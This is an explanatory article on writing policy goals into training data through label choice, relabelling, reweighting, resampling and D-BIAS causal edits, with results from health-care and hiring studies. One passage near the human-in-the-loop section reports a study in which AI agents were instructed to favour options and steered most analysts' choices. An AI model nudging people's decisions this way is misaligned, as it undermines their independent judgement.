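# Writing Policy Goals into Training Data

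## What it means to put a policy into a dataset

Machine-learning systems learn from recorded cases such as past loan applications, patient files or hiring decisions. An organisation that wants such a system to follow a policy can change how the system learns or change the records. Writing a policy into training data means changing the records so that an ordinary learning method picks up the policy along with the other patterns in them. A policy goal here is anything an organisation wants its decisions to achieve or respect.

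*D-BIAS* (Ghai and Mueller, 2022) presents a tool for removing social bias from tables of data. An appendix describes roughly this idea through an invented data scientist, Jane, whose software company gets more job applications than anyone can read. She has to build a program that filters out the weak ones. She has a table of past applicants, with columns such as work experience, age, gender and college rank, and a column called Job that records whether each applicant got the job. Then the company changes its policy and wants people with much more work experience than before.

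Jane can build a custom algorithm that includes the new aim, or she can alter the table so that experienced candidates get the job and then train "any vanilla ML algorithm" on the result. In D-BIAS, she would alter the table by strengthening the link from Work Experience to Job by some percentage. Ghai and Mueller offer this as a further use for their tool and report no trial of it. The 4,000 applicants are also invented, but the example is small enough to show every working part.

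### The working parts, and four ways in

The model is a formula with adjustable numbers. It takes in an applicant's details and gives out a probability, here the probability that the applicant gets the job. The label is the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, so in Jane's table it is the Job column. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions sit as close to the labels as they can, and the objective function is the formula that defines "close". When training minimises the formula, it is a loss function. A common one for yes-or-no labels is

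loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

where y is the label (1 for hired, 0 for rejected) and p is the model's probability.

Suppose a company turned down an applicant with twelve years' experience, so her label is 0. If the model gives her a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20, and training pushes the model towards lower scores for people like her. Changing her label to 1 reduces the loss for the same prediction to −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and training then pushes the score up. The loss formula stays the same. If enough experienced applicants are relabelled this way, a standard model, meaning an off-the-shelf method with its usual objective function, will learn to favour experience.

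The last part is the decision rule, which sets what action to take based on the predicted probabilities. For example, the rule might be to interview everyone with a probability above 0.5, or the 200 people with the highest probabilities.

Jane's company could bring in its new preference at any of four points:

1. It could choose a different label. The Job column records whom the company hired under the old policy. A column recording who was still doing well after three years might favour experienced people without further help (or might not).
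2. It could keep the label and change the values in the table, as Ghai and Mueller propose.
3. It could leave the table alone and write a custom objective, for instance the loss above plus a penalty each time the model scores a novice over a veteran.
4. It could train an ordinary model on the ordinary table and then bend the decision rule, with a cut-off of 0.5 for most applicants and 0.4 for those with more than ten years' experience.

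Computer scientists who work on bias, including Ghai and Mueller, call the last three pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. These categories don't cover the choice of label, because they apply to a dataset whose label somebody has already picked.

### Choosing the label is a policy choice

An employer wants to hire "good" salespeople, but no dataset has a column for "good". The employer uses sales figures instead because they are easy to monitor, and the hiring problem becomes one of predicting sales. Passi and Barocas (2019) give this example in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, for which they spent six months observing a corporate data science team. They found that people negotiate such translations over the course of a project, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. In the hiring example, predicting sales leaves out whatever else the employer cared about. *Ground(less)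 Truth* (2023) calls this loss "omitted payoffs bias".

The best-documented case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined a commercial risk score that health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had information that outsiders almost never get: the score's inputs, outputs and objective function, and the patients' later health. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and those above the 55th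 were referred to their own doctor for consideration.

Although the risk score did not use race, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 per cent. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia showed the same pattern.

The disparity came from the label, which was the next year's medical costs. The score predicted those costs well for both groups: among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year than a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, because Black patients received less care. The score therefore understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients.

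To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of the data, changing only the outcome to predict, and tested them on the remaining third. These are the results for the patients whom each model placed in the top 3 per cent of risk:

| Label the model learned to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
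|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

There is a reasonable argument for each of these labels. The programme exists partly to save money, which is a reason to predict cost. But choosing the first row means deciding to assign nurses to people whose care will be expensive, while choosing the third means deciding to assign them to people who will be ill. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the third.

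The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern: at equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84 per cent, with the same sample, predictors and training process. (The paper's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of the programme from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation that swaps healthier White patients for sicker Black ones until the two groups are equally ill at the threshold.) Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that no new statistical technique was necessary and that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm".

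Later work suggests that the fault is common and hard to spot. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on work with dozens of organisations and distinguish the ideal target, what an algorithm should predict, from the actual target, what it does predict. In their experience, a mismatch between the two was far more common than the better-known problem of having a sound target but too little data on some group. Their evidence is practitioners' experience rather than a survey, but their explanation of why the fault goes unnoticed is convincing. Routine checks compare predictions with the label, so they don't detect a wrong label. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) makes the same point with the example of a hiring filter that passes its fairness tests, all of which treat a biased proxy as the truth.

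Sometimes the stand-in is all there is. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that in this position more information can make a model worse. Suppose two people have the same arrest record and one of them lives in a heavily policed district. Fewer offences are enough to build that record there, so that person has probably offended less. A model that predicts arrests will nonetheless give the same person the higher score, because another arrest is more likely. Their rule is to drop a feature Z if, with the other features X held fixed, it correlates with the true outcome Y and the stand-in Y′ in opposite directions:

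sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

But usually nobody can observe Y, so the left-hand side rests on an assumption. Obermeyer's group had released a synthetic copy of its health data that includes a measure of need, and the idea held up in that data. At every programme size, a model that predicted costs without using past costs or demographics found more high-need patients than a model that used all the variables. It also enrolled more Black patients.

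Candidate labels can be compared with little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method, AEquity, for picking the least distorted of the same three health outcomes using data from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of those available. A well-chosen time window can also partly correct a weak label. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a model of homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its label is use of homelessness services, which misses people who sleep in cars or on friends' sofas. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter at some point, especially in winter, so the modellers made the window twelve months long to be sure it included a winter.

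A label can also reflect past decisions. If a family received help and the child then came to no harm, the record shows a low-risk child, even though the help may have prevented the harm. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) calls this decision dependency. If a model is meant to estimate risk without help, the simplest remedy is to train it only on families who received none, which works if the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the decision and the outcome. Zhang and Coston asked eleven language models to write the code for such predictions. When the prompt gave no hint, the first six models tested never handled the problem in child welfare or health care, while five newer ones handled it in 23 per cent of child welfare responses and 2 per cent of health care responses. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the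 success rate was 99 to 100 per cent.

### Correcting a record and encoding a policy

Correcting a dataset makes it truer, while encoding makes it match what the organisation thinks should have happened. The belief or preference encoded in the data is an encoded prior. One way to tell the two kinds of edit apart is to ask what could support them. Evidence about the past could show a correction to be right, but the only possible support for an edit that encodes a policy is that somebody with the authority to set policy wants it. D-BIAS has a separate stage for each. In the first, the user repairs a diagram of causes and the tool scores its fit to the data. In the second, the user's changes produce a new dataset.

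If a clerk enters "no" in the Job column for somebody the company hired, changing it to "yes" is a correction, which payroll records can confirm. A less trivial example is that medical files under-report illness among people with poor access to care, as *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes. If tests show that a patient had diabetes all along, adding the diagnosis is also a correction, even if fairness was the reason for checking.

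The cost label is harder to classify. The dollar figures were accurate, but reading them as a measure of illness was a mistake. Counts of chronic conditions are also accurate, so replacing the dollar figures with them doesn't falsify the history. Choosing to target chronic conditions rather than avoidable hospital stays is still a policy decision, because no chart review can show that one is a better aim than the other.

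*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) treats an under-sampled group as selection bias, which it separates from label bias. With selection bias, every row may be accurate even though the table misrepresents the population. Jane's table has 2,412 men and 1,588 women because Ghai and Mueller deliberately sampled too few women. Adding the missing women, or giving more weight to the women already in the table, is a correction as long as the company stops at the true mix of applicants. If two-thirds of real applicants are men and the company weights the table until half are, it is encoding a policy, even though the operation is the same.

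Outcomes can also be missing unevenly. A firm that wants to predict job performance has no performance figures for the people it rejected, a difficulty known as the selective labels problem, which *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) discusses. The standard repair divides each labelled person's loss by the probability that someone like them would have received a label, so that the few hires from a rarely hired group also represent the many the firm rejected. This too is correction, since it aims to recover what data on all applicants would have shown, but it can't help with a group the firm never hired.

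The company did reject the applicant with twelve years' experience, so her record is correct. Changing "no" to "yes" puts a false statement about the past into the table so that the model will learn the new rule. That isn't improper in itself, but it changes what the model's output means. Before the edit, a score of 0.7 estimated the chance that the company would hire such a person under its old practice, whereas afterward the score measures how well she fits the new rule. Unless the original table is kept, anyone who later uses the data to study how the company used to hire will get a wrong answer.

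Suppose, though, that the company rejected her because she was a woman. Whether flipping her label is a correction then depends on how the Job column is defined. If the column records who got the job, her label is accurate, and flipping it encodes a policy against discrimination. If the column is a stand-in for who was qualified, her label is wrong, and her file could prove it. By this test, much of what is called debiasing is encoding a policy, however good the reasons. In the appendix, Jane removes the influence of gender on college major, something the company "is not directly responsible for", and the number of women in the table with computer science degrees rises from 135 to 389. No evidence about these applicants' education would support the new figure, which reflects a judgement about which patterns a hiring tool should learn.

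### Two people called the human in the loop

Ghai and Mueller describe D-BIAS as a human-in-the-loop system. The human inspects the data table, decides which influences are fair, changes those that aren't, and approves the result. She may never see an application, yet her judgement affects every score the trained model gives. In many other discussions, "human in the loop" means someone who reviews the model's individual decisions and can overrule them. "Reviewer" is a clearer word for that job.

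The health study suggests that reviewers can repair only a little of the bias in a label. Doctors there saw the flagged patients' records and considered whom to enrol, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. If a lottery had filled the same places from the same bands of risk score, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, though a difference that small could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent. The 18.3 and 26.9 per cent figures come from simulations for one hospital, which leave out administrative factors that also affected enrolment, but the new label raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors did. Part of the reason is that patients below the 55th percentile of risk score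 were never put on a doctor's list, just as a recruiter at Jane's company would never read the applications that her program had filtered out.

The person who shapes the data can also be influenced, increasingly by software. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts worked with AI agents randomly instructed to favour one option or another. For the outcome measure, or label, 92 per cent of the analysts picked the one their agent favoured. Across outcome measures, comparison methods, target populations and weighting together, they followed the agent in 86 per cent of choices.

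## Relabelling and reweighting past cases

Relabelling and reweighting are the two oldest and simplest ways of writing a policy into a table of past decisions. Relabelling changes the recorded answers of chosen people. Reweighting keeps every answer but makes some people count more than others in training. *Classifying without discriminating* (Kamiran and Calders, 2009) introduced relabelling under the name "massaging" and tried it on credit data. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) compared it with reweighting and with a variant called resampling. Kamiran and Calders wanted to remove a gap between two groups, and most later work has the same aim, but the arithmetic also suits goals like Jane's.

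Suppose 100 people applied to Jane's company. It hired 30 of the 60 applicants in group A and 10 of the 40 in group B. The hiring rates are 50 and 25 per cent, a gap of 25 percentage points. The company's new policy is to hire from both groups at the same rate without hiring more people overall.

### Relabelling

Relabelling takes four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the unedited table and use it to score everyone's chance of getting the job. Kamiran and Calders call this model the ranker.
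2. List the rejected members of B from the highest score down, and the hired members of A from the lowest score up.
3. Work out how many labels to change in each group. The number is the gap times the sizes of the two groups, divided by the total: 0.25 × 40 × 60 / 100 = 6.
4. Change the first six people on B's list to "hired" and the first six on A's list to "rejected", then train the real model on the edited table.

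Group A now has 24 hires out of 60 and group B has 16 out of 40, which is 40 per cent each. The total is still 40 hires. Kamiran and Calders keep the total fixed because things like loans and university places are limited, and they prove that no smaller set of changes would close the gap without altering the total.

A model that reproduced the edited table perfectly would contradict the company's past decisions on 12 applicants out of 100. In general, each point taken off the gap lowers such a model's accuracy by 2 × (share of A) × (share of B) points, which is 0.48 here. Real models usually lose less, because they were already most likely to get the borderline people wrong. Accuracy here only means agreement with decisions that the company no longer wants to repeat. Kamiran and Calders admit that insisting on this measure is "debatable" when the labels come from a biased process, but they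 argue that any other measure would need a guess about whose labels are wrong.

Ranking the applicants involves a guess of that kind anyway. The ranker learned from the old decisions, so the "strongest" rejected applicants are those who most resemble the people the company used to hire. If recruiters had always undervalued graduates of a certain women's college, those graduates would rank near the bottom and relabelling would leave them marked as rejected. The method therefore assumes that the company ranked applicants roughly correctly within each group, and erred only by setting the cutoff too high for B and too low for A.

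The swaps can also hurt people for reasons unrelated to the policy. In Kamiran and Calders's ten-person example, the man relabelled as not hired is the only non-native hire.

### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting needs no ranker. Everyone with the same group and the same label gets the same weight:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

The top of the fraction is the share of applicants who would have that combination if group and hiring were unrelated. The bottom is the share who actually have it. For the hired members of A, the weight is 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8. The full set looks like this:

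| | People in the table | Weight | Weighted total | Total after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, hired | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 24 |
| A, rejected | 30 | 1.2 | 36 | 36 |
| B, hired | 10 | 1.6 | 16 | 16 |
| B, rejected | 30 | 0.8 | 24 | 24 |

Training multiplies each person's loss by their weight, so a mistake about a hired member of B counts twice as much as a mistake about a rejected one.

Both methods produce the same totals, with 40 per cent hired in each group, but the hires are different people. The relabelled table has 16 hires from B, six of whom the company turned down. The weighted table has only the ten real hires, each counting 1.6 times. If four of those ten happened to come through the same internship, the internship will look more important than it should. Reweighting therefore depends on the few people hired from B being good examples of whom to hire. It leaves each hiring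 decision as recorded and corrects the difference between the two groups' hiring rates.

The same arithmetic works for unequal target hiring rates, although Kamiran and Calders tested only equal ones. A weight is the number of people wanted in a cell divided by the number already there. Suppose B is the applicants with long work experience, A is everyone else, and Jane's company wants to hire half of B and a third of A. The wanted totals are then 20 hired and 20 rejected in B, and 20 hired and 40 rejected in A. The weights for hired and rejected applicants become 2 and 0.67 in B, and 0.67 and 1.33 in A. Relabelling would need ten changes in each direction, instead of the six needed for equal rates.

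For learning methods that can't use weights, resampling produces the same totals by copying some rows and dropping others, so the table actually contains 24, 36, 16 and 24 people. Uniform sampling picks the rows at random. Preferential sampling uses a ranker to pick borderline cases. It drops the six weakest hires from A and the six strongest rejects from B, then copies the strongest rejects from A and the weakest hires from B. With the same ranker, it drops exactly the twelve people whose labels relabelling would flip.

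Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on several datasets, including 48,842 American census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In those records, men are 19.45 percentage points more likely than women to be in the high-income class. Deleting the sex column barely changed the gap in a decision tree's predictions, which went from 16.48 to 16.65 points, because entries such as "husband" or "wife" in other columns carry the same information. Preferential sampling cut the gap to 3.32 points, while accuracy fell from 86.05 to 84.3 per cent. Always guessing "low income" would score about 76 per cent. Relabelling and preferential sampling generally gave the best combinations of small gap and high accuracy, and reweighting and uniform sampling did somewhat worse.

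Equalising the rates in the training data doesn't guarantee equal rates in the predictions, because how much of an edit survives training also depends on the learning method. A nearest-neighbour model bases each prediction on the most similar past cases. If it uses only one, a single flipped label can decide a new applicant's result, but if it uses nineteen, the other eighteen can outvote the flipped one. When Kamiran and Calders trained such models on relabelled data, both the accuracy and the remaining gap between groups rose with the number of neighbours.

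Kamiran and Calders themselves helped raise a more basic objection. In *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011), they and Žliobaitė pointed out that the existing methods remove the whole gap, including any part that attributes such as education can explain. Suppose the company had hired everyone with ten years' experience and nobody else, and that 30 people in A and 10 in B had it. Experience would then explain the entire 25-point gap, but relabelling would still change six people with that experience from hired to rejected and six without it from rejected to hired. Somebody might want that policy, but it would work directly against Jane's.

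### Letting an optimiser choose the flips

In the original method the ranker picks the flips before the real model exists. Bandi and Bertsimas (2021), in *The Price of Diversity*, choose the flips and fit the model in one optimisation. Each person i has details xᵢ, a label yᵢ of +1 or −1, and a switch zᵢ that is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it stays. Training uses the label yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), and the computer searches for the model settings θ and the switches z that together give the lowest loss:

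minimise over θ and z: Σ loss(yᵢ(1 − 2zᵢ), xᵢ, θ)

Without limits, this would flip every label that the model fitted poorly. One constraint therefore sets the number of flips in each group according to the gap the policy allows. For the 100 applicants and a target of zero, the formula again gives six flips in each direction. Another constraint concerns what Bandi and Bertsimas call meritocracy. Among people with a positive label, the average on chosen measures such as test scores may move by at most δ standard deviations. The solver alternates between fitting an ordinary logistic regression with the flips fixed and using the result to find better flips.

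They tried it on three real datasets. The results below are for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.

| Dataset and groups | Label | Gap in the data | Largest change in an average merit measure | AUC, ordinary model | AUC with flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law students, Black and White | Passed the bar exam | 30.3 points | 0.013 s.d. | 0.867 | 0.856 |
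| Florida defendants, Black and White | Given a "low" risk score | 29 points | 0.14 s.d. | 0.835 | 0.837 |
| Taiwanese credit card users, men and women | Will default next month | 3.3 points | 0.14 s.d. | 0.740 | 0.748 |

Bandi and Bertsimas conclude that increasing diversity lowers average scores only a little and sometimes raises them. Among the law students, average scores rose slightly when the gender gap closed.

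These losses are small partly because of how the study measures them. The figure for law students is an average over everyone who passes. Among Black students alone, the average admission test score of those passing fell from 30.90 to 30.27, and their law school grades fell from 0.74 to 0.89 standard deviations below the mean. The δ constraint also caps the loss in advance, so the experiment establishes only that enough flips exist within the cap. For the Florida defendants, the label is the output of a commercial risk tool, COMPAS, so the study can't show whether the people moved into the "low" group went on to reoffend.

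The method also standardises scores separately for each racial group, so that each student is compared with others of the same race. The finished model therefore needs an applicant's group to make a prediction. Kamiran and Calders had deliberately avoided this in their main design, which uses the group only during training.

Bandi and Bertsimas train a small decision tree to describe whose labels were flipped, which makes the policy readable. In the law school tree, among students with an admission test score of 27 and grades 1.1 standard deviations below the mean, a Black student who failed is relabelled as a pass and a White student who passed is relabelled as a fail. A dean could argue about that rule more easily than about a column of edited labels.

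The trees are less reliable than their accuracy suggests. By the paper's formula, closing a gap of 3.3 points means flipping fewer than 2 per cent of the labels. A tree that predicted "no change" for every credit card user would therefore be right more than 98 per cent of the time, compared with 84 and 89 per cent for the published trees on that dataset.

### How the methods fare in practice

Most of these experiments use a few public datasets and sort everyone into one of two classes. Government programmes more often have a fixed number of places to fill. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, tested resampling under that constraint in three projects they had worked on with public agencies and a fourth built on public crowdfunding data.

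| Setting | What the model predicts | Groups differ by | Places | Effect of resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Jail booking within 12 months | Race | 500 | No strategy gave a fair result |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Violation within a year | Median income | 500 | No strategy gave a fair result |
| School support, El Salvador | Student won't return next year | Age for their grade | 10,000 | Many strategies helped |
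| Classroom crowdfunding, US | Project won't reach its funding goal | Poverty level | 1,000 | Many strategies helped |

Lamba and colleagues measured fairness by recall, the share of people who truly needed help that the model put on the list. In the ordinary models, recall differed between groups by 30 to 100 per cent. The team tried six resampling strategies. Some equalised the sizes of the groups, some equalised the label rates within them, and some did both. Results were similar whether the strategies dropped rows or copied them. One strategy resampled only the disadvantaged group, so that half its labels were positive and half negative. Its effects ranged from almost nothing to large gaps in either direction, and in the crowdfunding data it left that group with no predicted positives. The team found no way to tell beforehand which strategy would work in a given case.

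Choosing a separate cut-off score for each group removed most or all of the gap in all four settings, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Other researchers had proposed this approach, and Lamba and colleagues had extended it in earlier work. It has an advantage in this comparison because it sets recall directly, while resampling changes the label rates and affects recall only indirectly. Lamba and colleagues didn't test relabelling or the exact Kamiran and Calders weights. Still, an agency that cares about missed cases can't count on a balanced training table to produce equal recall.

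Reweighting has done better in more recent comparisons, at least against other ways of editing data. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) found that it improved group fairness on all three benchmark datasets without changing any features or labels. A rival method that rewrites the whole table to hide group membership reached ideal fairness scores by removing every positive label in two of the datasets and making every label positive in the third, which made the result unusable. In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), which used synthetic data generated to protect privacy, reweighting lost some accuracy, but less than the other data-editing methods did.

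Researchers also continue to refine the older methods. *GFLC* (2025) scores each possible label flip partly by its effect on the ratio of the lower positive rate to the higher. In the 100-applicant table, that ratio is 0.5. Promoting one member of B raises it to 0.55, while demoting one member of A raises it only to about 0.52, because one person is a larger share of the smaller group. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) still uses the 2009 relabelling method as a baseline, and *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) tests reweighting alongside both kinds of resampling.

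The most useful recent work explains when reweighting does damage. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show what the weights do to a logistic regression that has the group as one of its columns. Each group's log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), shift by

log-odds of the overall rate − log-odds of the group's own rate

For the 100 applicants, this doubles the odds for everyone in B and cuts them by a third for everyone in A. A member of B who had a 33 per cent chance under the old model now has a 50 per cent chance, and a member of A who had a 60 per cent chance drops to 50. The smaller group moves further because the overall rate is always closer to the larger group's rate.

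That is what the hiring policy asked for, but in medicine it can be harmful. Ionescu and colleagues simulated 3,000 datasets in which the labels were correct by construction. In one condition, a minority making up 20 per cent of the population had a higher rate of illness than the majority, 13.5 per cent against 10. Reweighting halved the gap in positive predictions between the groups, from 4.1 to 2.1 points. It also raised the minority's false negative rate, the share of its true cases that the model misses, from 30.7 to 36.8 per cent, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' false negative rates shrank, but roughly three-quarters of that reduction came from the rise in the minority's rate. Overall accuracy, the figure usually reported, changed by less than a tenth of a point and so would not have revealed the harm.

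The weights only halved the gap because they cancel the raw difference between the groups, which here was about 0.34 in log-odds, but the difference with the other columns held fixed was 0.7.

The result would reverse if the minority's cases went unrecorded, say because doctors screened its members less often. The group would then look healthier than it was, and reweighting would raise its scores. An organisation can't tell from its file alone whether the difference between groups is real or, if it is, whether the policy should ignore it, so it has to decide both questions before using the weights.

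### What the edit leaves behind

After relabelling, nothing in Jane's table marks the twelve changed answers. The total number of hires is the same as before, so comparing it with payroll headcounts would not reveal the changes.

Reweighting leaves the past records unchanged and adds a column of weights. Anyone can recompute the weights from the formula, and deleting the column undoes the policy. But somebody who exports the table without the column, or feeds it to a learning method that ignores weights, will train a model on the old policy without noticing. AIF360, a widely used fairness toolkit, has a ready-made reweighting function that assigns one weight to each combination of group and label.

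Resampling leaves duplicate rows that are easy to find, but the records it dropped are hard to detect. If copies of the same applicant end up in both the training and test data, the model's test score is inflated because the model has already been trained on her record. Kamiran and Calders avoided this by editing only the training data and testing on untouched records. Editing a table before splitting it removes that protection.

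## Editing the causes behind the data

Relabelling and reweighting close a gap between two groups regardless of what caused it. D-BIAS, the tool for which Ghai and Mueller proposed Jane's edit, lets a person choose which causal links to change. It displays the table as a causal graph, with arrows (edges) running from each attribute to the ones it influences. After the person edits the arrows, the tool generates a new table to match.

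The case for working with causes is that similar gaps can have very different sources. Ghai and Mueller give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where 44 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants got in. Women had applied more often to the most competitive departments, and allowing for this left a small bias in women's favour. On a causal graph, the route from gender through department to admission is separate from a direct arrow from gender to admission, so a person can remove one without removing the other.

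### Drawing and correcting the graph

The first draft of the graph comes from the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts by linking every column to every other. It then runs statistical tests on pairs of columns and removes the link between any two that turn out to be unrelated, either outright or when other columns are held fixed. Finally, it applies a set of rules to give a direction to as many of the remaining links as possible.

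The algorithm's draft of the causal graph usually needs correcting. On the invented hiring table, the algorithm correctly found that work experience influences Job, but it couldn't determine whether age influences experience or the reverse. It also linked SAT scores directly to college grades, though both depend on scholastic aptitude, which Ghai and Mueller had deliberately left out of the table. On American census data, it wrongly drew an arrow from marital status to gender.

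The user repairs such mistakes by adding, deleting or reversing arrows. After each change, the tool shows whether the graph now fits the data better or worse. Fit alone isn't always enough to decide on a change, so the user also relies on knowledge from outside the table. For example, the user reverses the arrow between marital status and gender because people have a gender before they marry.

For every column with incoming arrows, D-BIAS fits an equation that predicts it from its direct causes:

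y = Σ b x + e

Here x is the value of a cause, b is the strength of its influence and e is a constant. For a yes-or-no column such as Job, y is a score that the tool converts into a probability. The user then switches from repairing the graph to editing it, lists all the routes from one column to another, such as from Gender to Job, and decides which are unfair.

### How an edited arrow becomes new data

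Each arrow has a slider that runs from −100 to +100 per cent and sets a multiplier, a. An untouched arrow has a = 1. Weakening it by 35 per cent gives 0.65, and strengthening it by 35 per cent gives 1.35. The multiplier can range from 0, which deletes the arrow, to 2.

D-BIAS generates new values only for the column that the edited arrow points to and for the columns further downstream. If the user deletes the arrow from Gender to Major, every applicant gets a new Major and then a new Job, while age and experience stay as they were. The tool works from causes to effects, using this equation:

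y = Σ a b x + e + Σ (1 − a) b r

The first sum is the influence that the person's own attributes keep after the edit. The constant e is the same as before. In the last sum, r is a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as x, so this term replaces the influence the edit removed. When the user deletes Gender → Job, a random value replaces the applicant's own gender in the score. Without the random term, everyone would get the same score if gender were the only cause of Job.

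Suppose each year of experience adds 0.1 to an applicant's score (b = 0.1). Two otherwise identical applicants with 2 and 10 years' experience then differ by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8. Jane's edit, which strengthens the arrow by 35 per cent, raises the difference to 1.35 × 0.1 × 8 = 1.08. These scores are log-odds, so the more experienced applicant's odds of getting the job rise from 2.2 times the other's to 2.9 times.

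That calculation leaves out the noise from the last term. With a = 1.35, this term becomes −0.035r, a random amount that the tool subtracts from each score. If experience has a standard deviation of 4 years, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, half of the 0.28 that the edit added to the difference. Making experience count more therefore also makes hiring in the new table somewhat more random.

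Finally, the tool shifts and stretches each regenerated numerical column to restore its original mean and standard deviation. For a column like Job, it adjusts the probabilities in small steps until the shares of "yes" and "no" are close to the original ones, stopping after about 50 rounds or as soon as the match gets worse. Each person then receives the label with the higher score. The number of hires stays roughly constant, so when some people gain a job in the new table, about as many others lose one.

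These edits change more of the record than a user might expect from the slider. Relabelling 12 of 100 applicants leaves the other 88 decisions as the recruiters made them, but D-BIAS regenerates the whole Job column, so every label comes from a formula. If the company hired someone because of a brilliant interview that the table doesn't record, that decision will probably disappear.

### Tests on three datasets

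Ghai and Mueller used the tool to reduce gender or race gaps in three datasets. One of them, COMPAS, is a file of Florida defendants, each labeled by whether they reoffended within two years. The "before" accuracy comes from a model trained on the original table without the gender or race column.

| Dataset | Arrows deleted | Gap between groups' labels | Accuracy | Similar people with different labels |
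|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented hiring data, 4,000 people | Gender → Job, Major | 11.1 to 1.7 points | 77% to 77% | 19.1% to 12.9% |
| Adult Income (US census), 3,000 people | Gender → Marital status, Work class, Hours per week | 19.3 to 6.2 points | 82% to 75% | 17.9% to 4.8% |
| COMPAS, 6,150 people | Race → Prior offences, Charge degree | 12.1 to 11.1 points | 67% to 63% | 33.9% to 2.2% |

The hiring data gave the neatest result. Deleting the direct arrow from Gender to Job cut the gap from 11 points to 6, and deleting the arrow from Gender to Major removed nearly all the rest. But the test was easy, because Ghai and Mueller had generated this table with linear equations, the kind that the tool fits. The steady accuracy also means little, because the company rejected about 78 per cent of applicants, so a program that rejected everybody would have matched the model's accuracy. The F1 score,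 which went from 0.59 to 0.60, is better evidence because it is harder to raise by always giving the same answer.

In the census data, the share of women earning over $50,000 rose from 12 to 21 per cent. Ghai and Mueller call the loss of accuracy slight, but it brings the model's accuracy down to about the score for always guessing "low income". The model was still doing better than that guess on F1 score, which fell from 0.69 to 0.63. The slider does at least allow milder edits. One that deleted the marital status arrow but only weakened the other two, by 25 and 75 per cent, left a gap of 9 points.

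The COMPAS edit nearly failed on the usual measure. It changed the table more than either of the other edits did, but the race gap hardly moved. Ghai and Mueller suggest that the data may lack some of the attributes that carry race's influence, or that linear equations are too simple. COMPAS does much better in the last column of the results, but mostly because the new labels come straight from a formula, which tends to give similar people similar labels whether or not it is fair. The hiring data improved least on this measure, and it is the only dataset where the user cut an arrow into the label itself, which added noise to the label.

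Another problem is that the gap compares labels in the edited table, while the trained model will judge real people, whose majors and working hours nobody has edited. A model trained on the edited hiring table still learns that computer science graduates get hired. Fewer of the real female applicants have that degree, so part of the gap would come back. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, avoid this problem by measuring gaps in predictions about real people who were not in the generator's training data.

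### The ten-person study

Eight graduate students and two software engineers tried D-BIAS and a rival tool in random order. Most had studied computer science, and most had no background in fairness research. Ghai and Mueller had built the rival for this comparison. It had a button that "debiased" the data, then paused briefly to appear to be calculating and showed the same figures that D-BIAS reaches at its best. Any difference in the ratings therefore had to come from how people worked with the tools.

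All ten participants completed five set tasks with D-BIAS while a moderator was on hand. They rated it higher than the rival for trust, accountability and understanding of the process, but found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. One participant said, "It feels like I have a say." All the differences in ratings were statistically significant.

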